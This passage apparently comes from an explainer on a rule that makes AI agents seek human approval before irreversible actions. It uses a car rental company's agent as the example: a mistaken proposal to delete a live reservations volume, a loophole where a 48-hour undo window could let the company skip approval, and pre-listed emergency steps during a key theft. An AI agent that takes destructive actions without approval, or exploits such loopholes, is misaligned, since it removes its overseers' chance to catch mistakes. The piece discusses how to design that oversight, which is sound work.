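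The agent that makes 300 changes an hour to a car rental database could work largely without interruption. At the rate Anthropic measured, only two or three of those changes would be irreversible, and most would affect one customer. If the agent proposes at 6 p.m. on Friday to delete a storage volume that it has mistaken for a test copy, the request must disclose that the volume holds 40,000 live reservations, which gives the reviewer an obvious reason to refuse. If the reviewer has gone home, the deletion waits until Monday and the company pays for a weekend of storage.

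If the cloud host lets customers undo deletions for 48 hours, the company could call this deletion reversible and skip the approval, even though the 48 hours would end at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before the staff returned. The clause should therefore treat an action as reversible only if someone is likely to notice a mistake and be able to undo it in time.

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on Sunday an attacker steals the access keys of 2,000 customers. The agent can stop the attacker from using the keys by permanently canceling them, which would normally need approval. If the company has tested and listed that step, the agent can take it at once, and a person must review the decision by 3 a.m. The agent also proposes to wipe the infected server, which holds the only copy of Saturday's bookings. Wiping the server isn't on the list, so the agent has to wait for approval. Meanwhile, it can disconnect the server,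 because staff can easily reconnect it.

The company needs someone on call all night to meet the one-hour limit. A small firm that can't afford this might list no emergency actions, and its agent would have to leave the stolen keys working until somebody woke up.
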